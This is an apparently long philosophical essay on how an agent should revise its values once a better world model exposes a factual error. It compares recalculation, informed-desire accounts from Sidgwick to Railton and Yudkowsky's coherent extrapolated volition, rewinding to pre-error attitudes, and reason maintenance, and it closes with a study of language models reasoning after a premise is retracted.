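Suppose a citizen values democracy both for its own sake and as a defence against corruption, and would turn down any benefit worth less than 10 to keep it. The citizen then learns that democracy does nothing to reduce corruption. If democracy itself accounted for 6 of the 10, the citizen should still refuse an authoritarian government that offers improvements worth 5. If it accounted for only 4, the citizen should accept. To recalculate the preference, the citizen has to divide the value between the two reasons, and may never have done so. Some decisions need only a rough estimate, since a citizen who is sure only that the figure lies between 4 and 6 can still refuse any offer below 4 and accept any above 6.

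Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, raises a doubt about the division between basic preferences and the rest. A father strongly wants to see A's on his son's report card, and the son gets them. This seems good for the father, even though his desire may be instrumental and he might have to think for a while to say why the grades matter to him. But if he wanted them only because he wrongly thought they predicted a successful life, strict recalculation would give the grades no value.

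Heathwood suggests that the important distinction is between finding something genuinely appealing and merely being disposed to pursue it. On that view, the father's desire would still count if the grades really delighted him. A defender of recalculation could also reply that if the grades still delight him after he learns the truth, he wanted them partly for their own sake all along. But this makes it hard to know in advance which preferences are basic. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, declines to take sides on whether instrumental desires count, partly because they are so hard to tell apart from intrinsic ones.

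### Outcomes the old agent never considered

Recalculation also assumes that U assigns a number to every outcome in the better model. Suppose the traveller learns that if spring B is the healing one, its water cures the illness but causes permanent deafness. The traveller gave 1 to getting well and 0 to staying ill, and never thought about recovering deaf. If that outcome has utility x, spring B now has an expected utility of 0.7x, while A still has 0.3, so B is better only if x is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

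Recovery with hearing intact should keep the old utility of 1, because that is the outcome the traveller had in mind. Colthurst's condition instead makes the two kinds of recovery average 1, so the worse the traveller rates recovery with deafness, the higher recovery with hearing intact has to score.

Economists and philosophers call discoveries like this growing awareness. Suppose the traveller realizes that perhaps neither spring heals, and gives this a probability of 0.1. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the remaining 0.9 divides in the old ratio of 3 to 7, which makes 0.27 for A and 0.63 for B. Their theory also assumes that the agent still ranks gambles over the familiar outcomes the same way, so the old utilities carry over, as basic preferences do in recalculation. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a similarly conservative approach in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

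In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to the rule for probabilities. In their example, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Someone then points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to their simply being good friends, although you had already considered both possibilities. If a new possibility can change how likely old ones seem relative to each other, it might also change how much you value old outcomes relative to each other. A traveller who is told that a cure can cause hearing loss may begin to care less about being cured.

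Even if the old utilities carry over, they don't determine x. A traveller who would rather recover deaf than stay ill, and would rather recover with hearing than without, can infer that x lies between 0 and 1, but the choice of spring depends on whether x is above 0.43. Strohmaier and Messerli count adding a missing comparison as a change of preference. On that view, the traveller's values would have to change even though none of the old ones was mistaken.

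Sometimes the agent can work out the value of a new outcome from its reasons for valuing the old ones. Perhaps the traveller wanted to get well for the life that health makes possible, and 0.4 of that life's value came from conversation and music while 0.6 came from things that don't need hearing. Then x is 0.6, spring B scores 0.42, and the traveller should drink there. This works because the new outcome consists of things the traveller already valued. If it contained something unfamiliar, such as a fruit with a taste unlike any the traveller knew, the traveller would have no existing values to recalculate from and would have to form a new preference.

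## The case for what a fully informed self would want

Full-information accounts hold that what is good for someone is what they would want, for themselves or for their actual self, if they knew all the relevant facts. For example, a traveller who has never tasted a fruit has no preference about its taste, but it may still be true that they would love it. On this view, an agent with a new world model would keep only the old preferences it would still hold once informed, and it could also gain new ones.

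### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this case in *Methods of Ethics*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that people call whatever they desire good. One problem with this idea is that people often want things that disappoint them, sometimes even when they foresee the bad result. Someone who knows that champagne will make them ill still wants it, because the thought of being ill has less force than the illness will have.

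Sidgwick therefore suggests that a thing's goodness depends on how much a person would want it if they thought they could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. For a person's good on the whole, the forecast has to cover all the consequences of every course of action open to them, and they have to imagine those consequences before choosing. The timing matters because some choices make people's desires worse. A person may sink into the life of a contented pig and never regret it, but Sidgwick doesn't accept the lack of regret as proof that they chose well. He admits that this is a complicated meaning for an everyday word like "good".

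### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaces the forecast with a procedure. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that Brandt called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't an actual school of therapy. The person brings the relevant available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Nobody may use prestige, value-laden language, rewards or artificial relaxation to influence the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would disappear. Brandt applies the test to things people want for their own sake, which recalculation does not change.

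Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives examples of the four kinds of mistaken desire that Brandt describes. Some desires rest on false beliefs, as when someone wants to become a stockbroker to please parents who in fact care more about their child's happiness than about financial security. Some come from advertising or the surrounding culture, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that might be satisfying. Others rest on generalizations from untypical cases, as when a person bitten by one dog assumes all dogs are apt to bite. The last kind comes from severe early deprivation, as when childhood poverty leaves an adult with a drive to accumulate wealth.

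Recalculation can deal with the case of the would-be stockbroker, and probably that of the dog, because both involve a false expectation. But the adult who accumulates wealth may have no false beliefs. Brandt thinks reflecting on where such a desire came from would weaken it. Piper doubts this, since remembering early poverty might strengthen the desire by giving the person grounds for self-congratulation.

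Brandt accepted that reflection would not change some desires. Piper reports that he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that reflection would diminish it, so a desire learned too firmly in childhood to change counts as rational. Sennett objects that this makes a compulsive eater's desires rational, even if the eater fully understands the danger. One could instead say that desires that information doesn't affect are neither rational nor irrational.

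The choice between recalculation and Brandt's test affects what a translation would preserve. Suppose the traveller has drunk at spring A for years and still feels drawn to it for its own sake after learning the true odds. If the attachment grew out of the false belief and was never part of the traveller's basic preferences, recalculation gives it no weight. But it counts as a rational desire on Brandt's test, because it persists after the traveller learns the facts.

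### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for them, so when we say that someone wants something bad for them, we must mean that it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

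If a person's deepest preferences are basic ones they already have, finding their true preferences only requires recalculating how to satisfy those basic ones. The traveller wants to get well, and the wish to drink at A conflicts with that. But Harsanyi's definition also allows information and calm reflection to change what a person wants at the deepest level.

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of what is good for society, even where these are someone's true preferences. A malicious person may have all the facts right, so this exclusion doesn't correct a factual error. An agent that wanted to drop its malice while moving to a better world model would need a moral reason to do so.

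### Railton's adviser

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems. That self would like to tackle a hard problem, but this has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. The opposite mistake is to overlook something that might help the labourer, such as an evening class, because someone who already knew everything would not want to attend. Both mistakes, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, arise because imagining that the person is informed changes the facts about them that determine what would do them good.

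In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means. The result is A+. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which Railton considers what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for itself. For example, a fully informed labourer might want to study theorems but could still recommend an evening class to the actual labourer.

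Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist choosing between milk and water. As *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) describes the case, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water.

If the informed self (A+) acts as an adviser to the actual self (A), it isn't clear what standards the adviser should use. Shemmer points out that if A+ wanted leisure for itself and hard work for A, we would think A+ perversely wanted to see A suffer, not that hard work was good for A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the account circular, since being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what the account is supposed to explain. An agent translating its own values could instruct A+ to serve the agent's present basic preferences, but then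 A+ would only be recalculating how to satisfy them.

Shemmer tries a weaker requirement, that A+ must be able to justify its advice to A, or at least to someone A has good reason to trust. If A+ had undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require, it might want A to convert too but be unable to show A that converting was reasonable. Shemmer concludes that this requirement limits the advice to what A+ could reliably convey, and that the resulting account conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people.

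### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses a similar idea to describe what a very powerful AI should aim at. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was would not be helping Fred by handing him box A.

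Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why it would be wrong to hand Fred box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred would be happier opening B and would regret having chosen A. He wanted whichever box contained the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known the facts, he would have picked B. These explanations all favor B, but they can disagree in other cases. Sidgwick's contented pig regrets nothing, although a better-informed person might have chosen a different life. Correcting the guess about where the diamond is suffices to show that someone who wants it should take B, but asking what an informed Fred would choose also covers cases in which learning something would make him stop wanting diamonds.

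Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition would be on how to program a safe one. Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask before he could answer. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the resulting volition to Fred as he is now. If the distance is short, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained it, but if it is long, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should keep to short distances, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer.

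The full proposal concerns humanity's shared volition, meaning what people would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. For example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, likewise lists better self-knowledge and more time to consider moral arguments as well as better information. An agent could use the part about information to correct its factual mistakes without accepting the rest.

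### Where the account goes beyond recalculation

Let U* be the utilities the agent would have after taking in the new information, with P, P′ and U as in the recalculation formula. If U and U* use a common scale, which is an extra assumption, the expected utility of an action a changes by

EU*(a) − EU(a) = sum over all states s of [P′(s) − P(s)] × U(outcome of a in s) + sum over all states s of P′(s) × [U*(outcome of a in s) − U(outcome of a in s)]

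Recalculation includes only the first sum. The second is the effect of information on the utilities themselves.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. Suppose this person assigns a utility of 2 to an apple and 0 to pineapple, but would assign 5 to pineapple after trying it. The person knows which fruit is on which plate, so there are no probabilities to correct and the first sum is zero. Recalculating from the person's current utilities favours the apple, while a full-information account favours the pineapple.

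A defender of recalculation can reply that the person wanted something enjoyable all along and didn't know that pineapple would be. Sobel considers this reply for a similar case about ice cream. The philosopher Donald Hubin takes a related approach, treating disappointment as a sign that the person never had a basic desire for what they got. The reply works well for food, because most people have a general wish to enjoy what they eat. It is less convincing for the labourer, who might come to value mathematical proofs for their own sake without ever having had a broader aim that the proofs satisfied.

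Information can also remove a basic preference. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, built by aliens, and if Alfred knew this he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. Recalculation would instead keep his wish but give Doggo's happiness a probability of zero, as it did with the explorers' wish to find El Dorado. Either way, Alfred stops trying to make Doggo happy, but the difference matters if the aliens then offer to make Doggo conscious for a small fee. Alfred's wish would give him a reason to pay, but only if he still has it.

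David Enoch asked why a theory that bases a person's good on desires should idealize them at all. Sobel's answer supports using the informed preference. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that such a desire is for the option as the person falsely imagines it, not as it is, and that a desire is more genuinely for its object if accurate information would sustain or create it. The argument fits Alfred, who cared about a puppy that never existed. It also fits the pineapple, because the person's present indifference isn't a response to how pineapple tastes.

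### Whether anyone could know what every life is like

A perfect forecast has to include what it would be like to live each of the lives open to a person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this makes the full-information approach "unworkable". A description of a life may not convey what living it is like. If the person instead tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how they experience the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anyone would. Erasing the person's memory between lives would solve that problem, but nobody would then be in a position to compare the separate verdicts.

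Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes a similar argument about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate either life, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

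Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Rosati's argument also applies only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the person's options, so it would not apply to an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Murphy's theory avoids the problem by using actual desires. Despite the earlier criticism, Sobel considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible ones available in 2009.

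One could also accept an imperfect comparison. If some well-informed versions of a person would prefer one life and some the other, perhaps neither life is better for that person. An agent translating its values also rarely needs to rank whole lives. The traveller who learns that the water of spring B can cause deafness has only three outcomes to compare, and could learn a lot about one of them by talking to people who have lost their hearing.

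### Whether the informed self has authority

Rosati also argues that a person might have no reason to care what their informed self wants. In Norlin's example, a person without empathy freely points out their friends' faults. The person's informed self must have empathy to understand how the friends feel, so it may want the person to be more tactful. The person may be as unmoved by this as someone who hates chocolate would be if an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wanted them to order chocolate pie. Rosati holds that what is good for a person has to connect with what they care about.

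Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) objects that a person's fully informed self may be too different from the actual person for its motives to matter. Learning everything about one's possible lives would take many lifetimes, and whoever had done it would be unlike anyone we know.

Railton answers the complaint that A+ is a stranger to A by saying that the facts about what A+ would want are really facts about A. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, explains that they hold because of A's dispositions in the actual world. A glass on a shelf is likewise fragile because of how it is now, even if nobody ever drops it. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show which of A's dispositions should count. A blow to the head would also change what A wants, and the result would depend just as much on facts about A's present brain. A defender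 of the account has to explain why changes from learning have authority when changes from injury don't, and some information might be so distressing that its effects would look more like an injury.

Sobel (2009) replies that people don't generally find a good alien just because they don't want it yet. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask for fear of forming new desires. Rosati also argues that the account identifies people with their current motivations and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers that those motivations include personal ideals, so a tactless person who wishes to be kinder has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

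Rosati allows that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. That is a sensible limit for an agent with a new world model. The traveller wants to know more about the springs in order to get well, so the preferences of a better-informed traveller who still wants to get well are relevant. If learning everything would turn the traveller into a hermit with no interest in health, the hermit's indifference is a much weaker reason for the traveller to stay ill.

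### Whether the order of learning matters

If information changed only the agent's beliefs, the order in which it arrived wouldn't matter. An agent that conditionalises on e and then f assigns each state s the probability P(s | e and f), and it would assign the same probability if it learned f first. Recalculation keeps the old utilities, so it gives the same ranking in either order.

Experiences can change a person's utilities, so their order may matter, as Sobel's example of first kisses suggests. Suppose a person samples a quiet life and an adventurous one, and rates whichever comes first a 6 and whichever comes second a 4, because the novelty has worn off by then. The person will prefer whichever life came first, even though they have sampled both in either order.

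Sobel mentions that a careful ice cream test can deal with such effects, for example by cleansing the palate between flavours and changing the tasting order. Averaging over the two orders would give both lives a score of 5, so neither would be better. Cleansing the palate between lives would mean erasing memories, which brings back the problem of comparing separate verdicts.

Yudkowsky expects a person's volition to depend on the path they take. Different possible futures of the hunter-gatherer Fred would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and recommends leaving options open where there is a lot of it. He would also give more weight to warnings from distant versions of ourselves than to their positive instructions. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, might not be a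 good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably be a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

### How much information a translation needs

Philosophers who defend informed desires disagree about how informed the person has to be. As Sobel notes, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. These differences matter for the traveller, who now has a better world model but still doesn't know which spring heals.

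| Version | What the informed self has | Does it know which spring heals? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | No false beliefs | Not necessarily |
| Lewis | Accurate imagination | Not necessarily |
| Brandt | Available information, vividly represented | Only if the available information settles it |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | Yes |
| Railton | Full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination | Yes |

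A traveller who doesn't know which of two springs heals would be wrong to try to copy the choices of someone who does. Suppose the traveller can also drink a herbal tea that is certain to cure the illness but leaves a slight cough, an outcome with a utility of 0.9. A fully informed traveller would go to the healing spring and never choose the tea. But the actual traveller knows only that one spring has a 0.3 probability of being the healing one and the other 0.7, so the better spring has an expected utility of 0.7, and the tea is the best choice.

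The traveller should therefore adopt the informed self's ranking of outcomes, U*, and combine it with the better model's probabilities. An old ranking of outcomes survives unless the information would change it. An old ranking of actions survives only if U* and the new probabilities support it together. For this purpose the traveller needs an accurate idea of what the relevant outcomes would be like, not complete knowledge of the world, so a standard closer to Lewis's is enough. (In 2025 the philosopher Fumagalli defended the use of modestly informed preferences.)

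Using U* also helps with x, the utility of recovering but being left deaf after drinking at spring B, which the traveller's old values didn't determine. On a full-information account, x is the utility the traveller would assign after learning what life without hearing is like. A traveller who can't learn this in advance has to estimate x. If it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, its average is 0.5, and spring B's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 for spring A.

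## The case for going back to before the error

The fourth proposal relies on the agent's actual past self, from before it made the mistake. The agent drops the values it built on the false belief, returns to its earlier attitudes and applies them to the better model. Yudkowsky calls this rewinding, in the same Arbital article that recommends continuing to value warmth after learning what heat is.

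For the traveller, rewinding and recalculation both start from the wish to get well, so both favour spring B. They can differ when a mistake has led the agent to new values that it now holds for their own sake.

### Caloric fluid

Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Yudkowsky imagines someone who likes warmth, accepts this theory and concludes that warm things are good because they contain caloric. This person has both a wordless liking for warmth and an explicit belief about what is valuable in it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles and that caloric doesn't exist.

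The person could stop valuing warmth, or find the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, perhaps electricity, and value that. A third option is to rewind, which means keeping the liking for warmth, discarding the theory about caloric and attaching the liking to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky describes this as retracing one's steps after following bad reasoning down a garden path.

Recalculation could go wrong if the person now values caloric for its own sake. The better model gives caloric a probability of zero whatever anyone does, just as it did with El Dorado. A warm room would then be worth no more than a cold one, unless the utility function also included the original liking for warmth.

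A careful search for substitutes would do better than Yudkowsky's example suggests. Electricity resembles caloric in that it flows, but particle motion has the effects once attributed to caloric, such as melting ice. De Blanc's map, which matches states by what each model predicts, would probably match a room full of caloric with a room full of fast particles. Rewinding has a clearer advantage when nothing in the new model has the effects attributed to the old thing.

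### God, the Hive Queen and private property

Suppose someone holds a divine command theory, on which being good just means being what God wants, and then stops believing in God. They could despair at God's absence. They could look for the closest thing to God and base the theory on that. Or they could give up the theory, go back to the moral feelings they had before it, and work out how those apply to a world without God.

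As with heat, each response is consistent, so the argument has to appeal to someone still undecided. Yudkowsky expects such a person to find rewinding the most attractive. The false belief was a central premise of the theory, so fitting the theory to the new model would take much more stretching than fitting the earlier feelings.

Going back to before the error isn't always possible. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that right action means obeying her. When they begin to suspect that she isn't omniscient, they have no earlier attitude to return to. They might decide to obey Queens who know a great deal, or try to build a Queen who knows as much as possible, though Yudkowsky thinks they would more likely ask the Queen what to do. People are in a similar position with inborn feelings that fit the world badly, such as a sense of moral responsibility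 that seems to require an incoherent kind of free will. They can adapt the feeling or give it up, but they can't return to a time before they had it.

In the last example, rewinding is possible but not required. Alice believes that ownership should pass only by consent. She started with ordinary human feelings about owning things and deserving rewards, and her parents told her, truthfully, that East Germany's economy did worse than West Germany's. Then she realizes that property consists of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges gases with an atmosphere that belongs to the public. She wonders whether anyone can own atoms.

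Alice could abandon the idea of ownership, start again from her feelings about it, or decide that people can own a changing collection of atoms and keep her theory as it was. No obvious factual mistake led her to the theory, and it fits the new physics without much change. Yudkowsky concludes that keeping it is a reasonable option, not that she ought to. She can't settle the matter independently by consulting her present intuitions, because the theory has influenced them.

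### Which moral theories to keep

Most moral theories fall somewhere between these cases, since people arrive at them through a mixture of true beliefs, false beliefs and loyalty to a group. Yudkowsky offers three possible rules for deciding which ones to keep:

1. Keep explicit moral theories wherever this doesn't require an enormous stretch.
2. Be sceptical of theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, even if there is an obvious way to keep them.
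3. Keep only the intuitions that people had before they formed any theory.

All three rules would probably reject divine command theory once the believer has lost faith in God. The first would let Alice keep her theory of property, and the third would take it away even though she made no factual mistake. Under the second, the result depends on how she reasoned. She might lose the theory there too, because a comparison between two countries is rather weak support for a principle about every transfer of property.

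Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides without choosing a rule. One argument for keeping theories is that a correction should leave a person's moral views much the same, except where it removes a definite error. Suppose Alice had also thought that rightness was a basic, irreducible property of the universe. Learning otherwise would change her understanding of the word "should", but she wouldn't have to throw out every belief she had expressed with it. A related argument is that Alice probably wouldn't feel helped if an adviser discarded a theory she cherished that had no factual flaw.

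However, people are very bad at constructing moral theories. Yudkowsky thinks that a large majority of today's moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people may choose principles mostly for how strongly they seem to support a favoured group. A procedure that tried to respect all of these theories might never reach a coherent result.

The best rule may depend on results nobody can yet predict. If people started again from raw emotion and true facts, they might end up selfish and angry, with most of their altruism gone. If they kept their theories, they might end up with a mess of claims about who is going to Hell. Yudkowsky suggests that one person could look at the outcomes and report only which rule to use. But the article also raises the objection that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that thought so little of a glorious death in battle, and so picked the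 rule we would consider wrong.

The arguments about normality and helping mainly support theories like Alice's, which involve no factual mistake, and give little support to theories that rest on one.

### The roots of opposition to slavery

Yudkowsky's remaining argument for keeping theories does apply to those that began with a mistake. Many of the convictions people value most in themselves, such as the belief that all sapient beings should have rights, are explicit theories that no one is born with. People may have reached them partly through factual errors, such as the belief that God created all human souls equal and loves them equally. Yudkowsky's main example is Christian theology's role in the rise of opposition to slavery. On this argument, throwing out such convictions is about as unlikely to turn out well as throwing out our brains and rerunning natural selection to produce new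 emotions.

The example assumes that the theology is false. Someone who still accepts it has found no error, so they have no reason to go back. The argument is for people who no longer believe it, or never did, and want to know whether they should still oppose slavery.

The historical claim has good support. *The Priesthood of the Believers* (2023) traces the Quakers' opposition to slavery to their doctrines that all people descend from the same first parents, that Christ offers redemption to everyone, and that the Holy Spirit instructs each believer directly, with no need for priests. As pacifists, Quakers also thought no war was just, which undermined a common defence of slavery, that captors had a right to enslave people taken in a just war. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting formally condemned it in 1758.

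The Quakers' arguments then spread. *The Role of the Bible in the British Abolition of Slavery* describes how Granville Sharp, later a leading abolitionist, found a work by the Quaker Anthony Benezet in a London bookshop in 1767 and had it reprinted. Benezet argued, among other things, that the law of Moses punished kidnapping with death. Wyatt-Brown, in *American Abolitionism and Religion*, traces the American campaign for immediate emancipation to Quakerism and evangelical Christianity, and distinguishes it from the Enlightenment ideals Thomas Jefferson had expressed.

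Other causes may have mattered too. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* reports that different historians have emphasized a new culture of sensibility, the interests of industrial capitalism or the upheaval of the American Revolution, though they agree that Quakers and Evangelicals were central. *The Priesthood of the Believers* concedes that no direct proof can connect a reason with its effect.

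Theology alone didn't determine whether Christians opposed slavery either. William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, owned slaves, and some Quakers took part in the slave trade during the movement's first hundred years. Religious writers in the United States argued on both sides, and *Seventeen Centuries of Sin* (Gutacker, 2020) examines the role of Christian history in that debate. A defender of rewinding could say that something else, such as sympathy for enslaved people, led some Christians to oppose slavery when others with similar beliefs did not, and that rewinding would keep that sympathy.

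The long history of slavery is weaker evidence against this reply than it seems, because the people who accepted slavery didn't have a better world model. According to *The Priesthood of the Believers*, only a few isolated individuals in any culture seriously opposed slavery before the Quakers did, although people everywhere were presumably capable of sympathy. Rewinding would combine that sympathy with accurate beliefs about the enslaved people, and history doesn't show what that combination would have produced.

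The Quakers also had reasons that would survive a loss of faith. Benezet argued that Black people had the same abilities as white people and could learn as much if they had the same opportunities. This is true and doesn't depend on God, so a Quaker who lost their faith in 1770 could have gone on opposing slavery for reasons like this one. Even the belief in common descent has a counterpart in modern biology, which holds that all living people share ancestors. The Quaker example is a serious objection to the third rule, which discards every explicit theory, but a weaker one to a form of rewinding that checks which reasons remain.

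The argument also protects bad theories. A slaveholder who thought God had ordained slavery might have valued that conviction just as highly and been just as reluctant to lose it along with the theology. The high value we place on opposing slavery gives us a reason to keep opposing it, but it doesn't support a general rule that theories built on mistakes should survive.

### The ghosts of the ancestors

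John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The obvious answer is that it has nothing to do, because no ghosts are unhappy. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, makes the case harder by imagining a community in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. Its members use this aim to justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives. If one of them discovers that there are no ghosts, these values could come out of the correction in several ways:

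- The person stops explaining the values in terms of ghosts but otherwise keeps them as they were.
- The person drops every value they explained in terms of ghosts and keeps only the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- The person keeps what they would have come to value anyway and drops what the belief in ghosts had distorted.
- The person keeps the values and the explanation but reinterprets the explanation, so that "pleasing the ancestors" now means something like living as they would have approved of.

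Demski describes the first three, and the fourth resembles the search for the closest thing to a God. A strict rewind leads to the second, which is also the most alarming because the person in Demski's example ends up attaching little value to truth, life or family. The third is more attractive, but the person has to work out what they would have valued without the belief, which may take more than remembering their earlier attitudes.

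Demski doesn't think every such discovery is a problem. If the person's existing beliefs already determine how they would respond to the news, and they trust that response, a helper can follow it. The difficulty arises when they don't trust it. They would eventually find something to believe and do, but they have no confidence now that it would be good. They would want to think carefully, or to know how a wiser version of themselves would react, before anyone treated their first reaction as their true values.

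### Whether there is anything to go back to

Some agents have no attitude from before the error to go back to. The water-fetching machine was built with its utility for spring A, and only the programmer can go back to the earlier wish for someone to get well.

People can have the same problem. Children learn what exists and what matters at the same time, often from the same adults. Someone who grew up believing in the ancestors' ghosts may never have had an attitude to honesty that didn't involve them. Someone who did have one must now recall it with a mind shaped by years of believing in ghosts.

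An attitude that came before this particular error would be enough, even if other false beliefs came earlier, but those may need correcting too. Suppose a girl believes at five that thunder is her dead grandfather's anger at liars, and at ten that God punishes lying. As an adult she gives up both beliefs. Going back to before the second belief leaves her with a dislike of lying that rested on the first, so she has to go back further. If this continues, she will be left with a small child's feelings of comfort, fear and attachment, which give little guidance about how to treat strangers.

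She can stop earlier by asking what the five-year-old's dislike of lying amounts to without the thunder. But then, instead of rewinding, she is deciding whether to carry an attitude into a new model despite its mistaken origin, as Yudkowsky recommends for inborn feelings.

### Going back by date or by reasons

An agent could go back to before the error by dropping every value it acquired afterward, or by dropping only the values that no longer have any support. The computer scientist Jon Doyle developed a method of the second kind, called reason maintenance, for revising a reasoning program's beliefs. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that the program records its reasons for each belief. When it loses one of these reasons, it keeps the belief only if an independent reason remains. The records can cover desires as well as beliefs.

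Suppose a member of Demski's community first heard about the ghosts at the age of six, and has these values as an adult:

| Value | When acquired | Reason apart from ghosts | Rewinding by date | Rewinding by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing | Before six | Enjoys it | Keep | Keep |
| Honesty | After six | Friends rely on each other's word | Drop | Keep |
| Reading | After six | Enjoys it | Drop | Keep |
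| Diligence | After six | None | Drop | Drop |
| Offerings at graves | After six | None | Drop | Drop |

Rewinding by date discards reading, which never had anything to do with ghosts. Rewinding by reasons keeps reading. It could also keep diligence if the person thinks that honest people do the work they promised, because honesty has its own support and can in turn support diligence. But if honesty and diligence had supported only each other, both would be discarded, because Doyle's method rules out circular arguments.

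The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors object that people rarely remember why they believe things, and often keep believing them after the original evidence has been discredited. Gärdenfors adds that recording every reason wouldn't be worth the effort, since people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle replies that a useful method needn't imitate human psychology, and that Gärdenfors gives no evidence for his claim about effort. Still, an agent that kept no record of its reasons must reconstruct them before it can use the method.

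Harman also thinks that people are entitled to keep a belief until they have a particular reason to give it up. Doyle shows that reason maintenance can allow for this by giving each belief an extra reason, which holds as long as nothing has directly challenged the belief. If the person in the table did the same for values, diligence would survive, since the discovery about ghosts doesn't directly challenge it. The offerings would survive too, unless the person counted having no one to receive them as a challenge. With this addition, the method nearly reproduces the old values, and the outcome depends largely on what counts as a challenge.

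An experiment with AI systems shows how easily a reasoner can discard too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten language models to choose whichever candidate had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. In one example, candidate B had both priority and the highest score, so B was still the right choice after the researchers withdrew its priority. In cases like this, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. It was 93.1% when the withdrawal made a different candidate correct.

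Asking the models to give a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Instructions to reconsider the remaining evidence generally helped only a little, while training on similar problems helped much more. The experiment tested choices under stated rules, which are much simpler than a person's values. But the models often abandoned a sound conclusion because one of its supports had been removed, and rewinding by date leads to the same error.

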